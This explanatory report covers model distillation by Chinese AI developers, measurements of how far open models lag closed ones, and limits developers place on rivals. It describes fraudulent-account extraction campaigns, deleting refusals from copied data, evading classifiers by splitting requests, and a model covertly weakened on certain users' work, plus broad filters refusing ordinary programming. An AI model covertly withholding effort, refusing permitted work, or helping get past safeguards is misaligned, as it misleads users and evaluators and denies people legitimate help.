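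The gain may also be narrower than it looks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks the training data didn't cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Later models trained on another model's output did better, probably in large part because they learned from reasoning that led to checkable answers.

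A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests they cared about. Lambert adds that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a follower has to do research to find out which data help. An open-weight teacher may work better for the follower than the leader's best model.

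Opinions differ on whether a follower can use this route to overtake the leader. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, apparently has a similar worry. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he barred the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models because doing so could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. (Another report attributes the ban to fear of American retaliation.)

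Lambert thinks a student model can surpass its teacher. His example is Claude Sonnet 3.5, which for a time was better than Anthropic's larger Opus model. He believes Sonnet owed much of its quality to distillation from versions of Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models and could add its own research. A follower could likewise use distillation to close most of the gap with the leader and then rely on reinforcement learning, provided it had the chips.

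### Whether safety carries over

Some of a leader's safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests and the staff who investigate misuse, work outside the model, so they cannot pass to a student model. The leader's model also has trained behaviors, such as refusing to help with a weapon, which can pass to a student only if the training data contain examples of them. A follower that buys millions of answers about programming will collect few refusals, and it can delete those it finds.

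Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another developer distils the model. It also says that, in Anthropic's own research, distilling a leading model helped student models gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the data contained little about those subjects. Better general reasoning could explain this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation, but earlier independent work makes the loss of safeguards plausible. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

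Training data can also carry unintended traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so a rival that builds on its own base model is unlikely to inherit the leader's good or bad traits this way.

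Chen and colleagues needed few training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, so a follower that wanted the leader's safety behaviour could probably get much of it at low cost. But followers choose what to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless substitutes for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. A follower that copies only the abilities it can sell can save money on safety as well as on research.

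### What developers have reported

OpenAI accused DeepSeek first. It began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out in early 2025, and on 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). The News quotes a more specific claim, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically obtain American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

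Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified each developer with high confidence, partly from technical records of the requests.

DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning and included grading with rubrics, so that Claude acted as a reward model. Moonshot's covered reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and computer use. MiniMax concentrated on coding by agents and on tool use. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

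In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The table combines Anthropic's February and September disclosures with figures for Zhipu and Xiaomi from *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The periods differ, so the later figures can't be used to rank the developers by how heavily they use Claude.

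| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
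| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from their own models. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training and used the rest only to serve customers.

Alibaba also used Claude as a researcher and programmer, according to Anthropic. Claude helped it build infrastructure for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and study model architecture. This help could matter more than the copied answers, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure its value.

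American security agencies went further than the companies, claiming in a joint advisory of September 2026, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to AP. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation was a neutral, common method, according to a translation of its statement in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models.

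Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American developer Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally. The example suggests that developers with plenty of money also find distillation useful, though it doesn't answer the charge of fraud.

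### Does the followers' progress depend on it?

Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid advances of Chinese developers "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its evidence shows that these developers went to some trouble to get Claude's outputs and targeted its strongest abilities. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model is especially hard to explain as ordinary use.

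Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on text that Claude wrote. This suggests that Claude's outputs reached the training data, but it doesn't show how much they improved the models.

To measure that, somebody would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. The accused developers could run this test on their own models but have little reason to publish the results. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from distillation in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figure with this claim. The gain also depends heavily on the model being trained, because one that is already good at coding has less to learn from Claude than a weaker one does.

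At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February disclosure come to 300 million tokens, worth about $4,500. Lambert expected this data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. He took the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. He estimated that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor.

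The September figures weaken the argument based on volume. At the rate Anthropic reported for July, DeepSeek would have made 150,000 exchanges in just over four hours. In August, before the September disclosure, Lambert still described the samples for reinforcement learning as very few.

His other argument, which doesn't depend on volume, is that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training, and the teacher's share of the final result shrinks as developers do more reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as advanced physics. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls frontier models' outputs a fantastic way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

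In July, a White House adviser claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (The News, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*). China denied it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have learned from earlier Claude models.

Other observers are just as divided. Just Security argues the disclosures prove that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The Straits Times reports that a US official told Reuters the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Interconnected expects losing access to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data.

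Almost none of these sources are neutral. Anthropic and American officials want restrictions, people close to Chinese developers want credit for their engineering, and Lambert builds open models with the same kind of data. But Lambert's argument relies on how post-training works, which other researchers can check. The available evidence fits a substantial benefit in particular skills, especially coding by agents, much better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy. The phrase "in significant part" could mean anything between the two.

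Distillation might not change the race much, even if it contributes a lot to diffusion. If it made up half of all diffusion in Gan's scenario and then stopped, the follower would take about three months longer to catch up.

EconoTimes reports that new safeguards at Anthropic left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to the company's early results from October 2026. This may be a partial test of how much Anthropic's rivals depend on Claude. If they depend on it as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models that begin training after October 2026 should improve more slowly, especially at agentic coding. If they don't, their developers either needed Claude less than Anthropic believes or found another model to distill.

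## How far followers are behind the leaders

If renting a leader's AI helps followers a great deal, it should affect how far behind they are. Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, because researchers can test both and know when each came out. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the results also give a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. They are much less informative about followers that keep their models closed, such as Meta.

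### From scores to months

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Epoch averages it over a longer period. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months and the gap was about 7 points on the index. From January to May 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

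Epoch AI's four-month lag for 2026 is shorter than the 8-point gap implies, because of how it defines catching up. The leading score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take 6.4 months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, even though the older model is probably better. If the open model had to have the higher central score, the average lag would be six months. That makes six months the better central estimate, while four months is close to the shortest lag consistent with the scores.

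How far Kimi K2.6 was behind the leaders depends on whether small score differences count. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had led with 150.0 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to outscore Kimi K2.6, at 153.5. By central scores, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. But it was less than three points below Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI models that took the lead in December. If those differences are too small to count, no model was clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6's score until 5 February 2026, and the lag was two and a half months.

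### Tests the follower has not seen

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, estimates of the lag based on public benchmarks would be too short.

According to DeepSeek's own results, its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, was about as good as American models released two months earlier. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

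| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The private tests may also simply be harder. Nearly every strong model gets the mathematics right, so that test can't separate them.

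To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

with σ as in the formula for reward models. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 is far enough ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to have more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

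CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The drop from DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag to six months probably doesn't mean that Chinese developers were catching up, because the two Chinese models scored within about two percentage points of each other on the seven tests outside cyber security that CAISI gave both. A model of the same ability released two months later should have a longer lag. GLM-5.2 was better at cyber tasks, but CAISI's July results also leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been especially weak.

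### Cyber security

Governments have measured the lag most closely in cyber security, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence, because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

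AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Such a jump widens the capability gap immediately but increases the time lag only gradually. Once a follower reaches the leader's pre-jump level, its lag grows by a day every day until it produces a model as good as Mythos Preview.

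In tests in July, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, an open model a month older than Kimi K3, had reached only step 11, so open models were improving quickly.

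Newer and independent measurements mostly fall in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones at attacking computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models judge the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

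| Measured by | Follower | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by central scores) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

### Whether the lag is shrinking

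*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that followers are catching up faster each time. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. Open models took about 17 months to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did in July 2024, and 8.5 months to pass o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. By the paper's account, a leader pulls ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out how the leader did it and catch up.

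The result rests on only three eras and depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the latest era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time no longer halves. Cloutier and colleagues also measure the time to reach a fixed target, but the leaders keep improving while the follower catches up to it. For example, Kimi K2.6 had barely passed Opus 4.5 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

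The choice of benchmark can also create a trend. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the lag on one popular index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't trust the forecast, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average lag had held steady at just under five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

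Claims that open models have caught up often rely on results in a single subject. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. A follower can match the leader in one profitable field and still be months behind in most others.

### Closed developers overtaking one another

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took the lead from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and lost it on 11 December. It regained the lead on 19 February 2026 and lost it again two weeks later.

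In the last three of those changes, the new leader was only about one point ahead. The confidence interval for a single model is about ten points wide, so some of the 17 changes may be measurement error. The order also depends on when companies release their models. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

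New models also come out much more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed developers released one every 213 days on average in the first era, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days in the present era. A four-month lag used to put a follower less than one release behind, and now puts it more than two behind.

For a leader deciding how much to spend on safety, the nearest closed rival probably matters more than the best open model, because it has similar chips and may be only weeks behind. But it is unclear from the changes of lead whether these developers caught up by using each other's AI. Each sometimes leads and sometimes follows, so any help they get from one another largely cancels out.

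### How much less compute a follower needs

A follower with fewer chips can stay a fixed time behind only if later developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose that the compute needed falls by a factor f each year and the lag is L years. To match the leader's old model, the follower then needs

follower's compute = leader's compute / f^L

Estimates of f, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, differ widely. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, puts it at 16 to 60. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for language models is about 3. A follower six months behind the leader would need 58% of the leader's compute if f is 3, 25% if it is 16, and 13% if it is 60.

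The two estimates measure different things. Epoch's is based on how well models predict text, so it covers the first stage of training and leaves out improvements in post-training. The MIRI estimate is based on the least compute used to train a model that reaches a given score on tests of ability, so it includes post-training, better data and distillation. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs also benefits from the compute that went into the leader's model, but that compute isn't counted in the follower's total.

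Some of the difference may reflect how efficiently each developer uses compute, rather than progress over time. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that GPT-5 took about an eighth of the training compute of Grok 4, which the American developer xAI had released four weeks earlier. GPT-5 still scored higher. Nobody could have discovered and applied an eightfold improvement in four weeks, so the two companies must have differed in efficiency. If a less efficient developer reaches a level first and a more efficient one reaches it later, the fall in compute looks like rapid progress.

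Estimates from individual pairs of models vary widely for the same reason. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemma 2 27B came out a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and scored slightly higher with a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months, with about an eighth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 4,000-fold a year, which is implausibly fast.

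A follower may need much less compute than a leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower, using roughly 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute. This fits the higher estimates better than Epoch's lower one. However, the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may do better on public benchmarks than in ordinary use.

### The concern against the trend

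The AI that followers could rent became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. If it had helped them more than it helped the leaders, the lag should have shrunk. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and Dborin's stayed flat. AISI reports the clearest reduction, but it covers only cyber security. The trend therefore gives little support to the idea that access to stronger models lets followers catch up.

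Followers may be getting help from the leader's AI even if their lag stays constant. A follower that is always six months behind must move as fast today as the leader did six months ago. When the leader speeds up, the follower has to speed up too, and it may do so by renting AI. If the leader gains equally from its own AI, the lag may not change, even if neither could have kept up its pace without the AI.

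The capability gap has sometimes widened without a clear change in the time lag. In Epoch AI's scores, the best open model was 5 points behind the best closed one on 28 May 2025 and 8 points behind on 23 April 2026. Over those eleven months, the best closed score rose by 12 points and the best open score by 9. Both dates fall within days of a major open release, so the comparison is fairly even, but two dates can't establish a trend.

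Rented AI might have helped followers even if the lag held steady, because the lag should have lengthened if the leaders' compute grew faster than the followers'. Meta is an interesting case because it has plenty of chips. By Epoch AI's scores, its Llama 4 Maverick was about seven months behind OpenAI in April 2025, and its Muse Spark was only two months behind a year later. The extended version of Gan's model predicts this kind of improvement for a follower with enough compute to use the AI it rents. However, Meta also reorganised its AI research under a new head during that year, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with other companies' AI.

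Distillation makes the trend harder to interpret, because it can shorten the lag even if the rented model can't do useful research. It may also help more in some subjects than in others. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. This could happen if the leaders' safeguards block requests for exploits, leaving a distiller few examples to copy.

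Tuning models to benchmarks makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. If followers do more of this over time, the measured lag can stay flat while the real lag grows. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November 2026 so that developers can't train on most of the test. Scores from before and after the change are therefore hard to compare.

Unreleased models have a similar effect. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Fable, the version of Mythos for general use, was released 114 days after Mythos finished training. If followers release their models immediately and leaders wait four months, the true lag is four months longer than the lag between public releases. The measured lag also changes whenever leaders change how long they wait, even if nobody's research has sped up or slowed down.

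Finally, the effect may be too small to detect. In the earlier calculation from Kwa's figures, a follower that replaced its own AI with a better rented one did research about 13% faster. Open models have gained roughly 14 points a year since late 2024, so a 13% increase would add less than two points a year. Only a very large effect could show up in the index, because the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

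### A comparison that would isolate the effect

An experiment could separate these causes. Several research teams would get the same chips, base model and number of people for a few months. Half of the teams, chosen at random, could use the leader's newest AI, and the rest could use only the best open-weight model. Within each half, only some teams could train on their assigned AI's outputs. An outside body would then test all the teams' models on private questions.

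Among the teams that could not train on outputs, the difference in results between those using each kind of AI would show how much the leader's model helps as a researcher and programmer. The further gain among teams that could train on outputs would show how much distillation adds. To find out whether followers benefit more than leaders, the organisers would have to repeat the experiment with a leader's staff and supply of chips. That would be expensive, and leaders would have little reason to publish the result.

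A sudden loss of access could provide weaker evidence at lower cost. If a leader cut off some followers and not others, researchers could compare how each group's progress changed over the next year. They would need to know how many chips each follower had, whether it switched to another model, and why the leader cut off those followers. The reasons matter because a leader is likely to act first against the rivals that are catching up fastest, and those might have slowed down anyway.

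## Limits that developers put on rivals' use of their models

Leading developers have already restricted some rivals' access to their models, though not as experiments. The most disputed case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave the general public Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, and gave a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. At first, Anthropic also made Fable 5 give weaker help to anyone trying to build a frontier language model, without telling those users.

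### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the limit in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that runs the first and most expensive stage of training), the infrastructure for training across many chips, and the design of AI chips.

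Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A much larger share of those organisations' own requests could have been affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened Claude's answers to 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would have been 3%.

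Willison also quotes the list of possible methods. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before the model read it, add "steering vectors" to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or attach a small set of extra trained parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly in a way that looked like distress. The version it launched did not increase these signs.

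Fable 5's safeguards for cyber security and biology were visible to users. When a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks each request) detected a risky subject, the user saw a notice and got an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

In the system card, Anthropic gives a safety reason for limiting help with frontier development. It worries about speeding up other developers whose systems could be as dangerous as its own but without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and a classifier also limits the help available to people who are willing to break those terms.

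Anthropic's documentation for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the restricted category more commercially, as help with developing "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The two descriptions cover different groups, because this one includes careful competitors and may leave out reckless developers with no commercial ambitions.

Anthropic said it hid the limit to save time, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms.

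### Two days of protest

Objections began within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) reported several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, whose work on open models the limit could affect, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the limit greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, expected it to harm medical research that depends on AI.

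Many critics objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the hidden limit the damaging part and accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cyber and biology filters, though they were frustrating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also called the hidden version a serious mistake. But Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

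On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card the next day.

### What remains of it

Anthropic kept the restriction but no longer hides it. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the narrow set of frontier development tasks that the restriction covers. The page adds low-level code for "certain non-standard chips" to the infrastructure and chip design in the original list. Anthropic doesn't say which chips. If they include Chinese ones, this addition would especially inconvenience developers that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips.

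Later models vary, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

| Model | Help with frontier model development |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, at release | Weakened without notice |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Visible switch to an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | No restriction of this kind |
| Fable 5.1 | Visible switch to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible switch to Opus 5 |

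Rivals can still use Claude to build models, but the limit keeps them on an older or weaker version for the most sensitive part of the work. For example, they can use Opus 5 for the tasks that Opus 5.5 refuses. In June, they had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for such work. On FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% and Fable 5 scored 46.3%. On the hardest subset, they scored 13.4% and 29.3%.

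The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user didn't type can trigger them. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then moves to the weaker model and stays there until the user switches back. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal labelled with its category unless they have set up a substitute model. If they have, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour.

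Anthropic also charges for refused requests in this category, even when the model has written nothing, to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. As of September 2026, it charges for refusals only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, so by then it had a visible safeguard that it considered accurate. That weakens the case for secrecy, although Anthropic had claimed only that a visible safeguard would take longer to build.

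Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 apply a stricter limit to attempts to extract their reasoning, which would help a rival distil the models. They block these attempts outright and offer no substitute.

### Whether a developer should limit rivals this way

The main argument for the limit is enforcement. A ban in a contract works best on customers who give their real names and worry about being sued. A rival that opens false accounts ignores the contract, but a classifier still screens its requests. The tasks the limit covers also matter most to developers with enough chips to train a frontier model, and those developers may gain the most from a leader's AI.

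A rival can get around the classifier by splitting its work into pieces that look harmless, or by using another company's model. The published examples of restricted work also leave out much of what a rival could use Claude for. For instance, they don't include creating practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to do.

Hiding the limit would make such workarounds harder, because a rival wouldn't know which requests had triggered it. But a large developer could give the same problem to several models and notice that Fable 5 did unexpectedly badly, while a student with one subscription would be much less likely to find out. Secrecy might therefore mislead small users for longer than it would mislead the rivals Anthropic was worried about.

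Covert weakening also casts doubt on answers that Anthropic has not weakened. Every model makes mistakes, so a researcher who gets a poor answer about training infrastructure can't tell whether the question was too hard for the model or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The same doubt would affect outside tests of how well AI does AI research. A hidden limit could make a model look less capable than the version its developer uses, and governments could then underestimate how fast AI research is becoming automated. When the developer discloses the switch to another model, testers at least know that they have measured a different one.

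In the system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude might act against Anthropic's wishes by undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers. This is awkward because Anthropic designed the first version of the limit to make Claude do a mild form of the same thing. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the limit and that withholding effort is different from sabotage, but users would struggle to tell the difference.

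Academic and safety researchers can also run into the limit, because some study how pretraining affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic says the limit shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research but acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. Even a very accurate classifier would catch some of these researchers, because the requests it looks for are so rare. Suppose it flags 0.03% of requests, or 300 in every million. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 ordinary requests, about 100 of those 300 would be false alarms.

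Visible safeguards can produce many more false positives. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Some of those tasks may have involved security, but the figure shows how often a broad filter can interrupt ordinary programmers' work.

The objection about market power is that the developer is exempt from its own limit. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out in Goldman's article that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. The frontier would then keep advancing and the leader would pull further ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress. If a leading company's internal models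 become much better than those it sells, it could gain a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in fields such as cyber operations.

Anthropic's best reply is that a careful leader can use a longer lead to make its models safer. This justifies the limit only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, which the limit does not ensure. Fist and colleagues propose that, if automated AI research becomes dangerous, developers move staff and compute out of the riskiest internal research and into safety work or services for customers. This would slow the leader's own research and could give its customers more access, whereas the Fable 5 limit restricts customers but not the leader's research.

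### Limits on rivals and limits on misuse

Other developers also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. OpenAI's terms have included such a ban since at least 2023. These bans are easy to impose, but a seller can enforce them only if it finds out who is breaking them. Amodei's admission that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at keeping other developers from using its models suggests that this is hard.

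Developers have also cut off companies because of who owned them or was about to. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes AI programming tools. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, a competing programming tool, after SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor.

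Anthropic's regional ban has more than one motive. The company already refused customers in China and some other countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned from those countries. It cited the risks that such companies might help hostile military and intelligence services and that they would use Claude to improve their own models.

| Limit | Date | Main stated reason | Mainly aimed at |
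|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on building competing models | By 2023 | Competition | Rivals |
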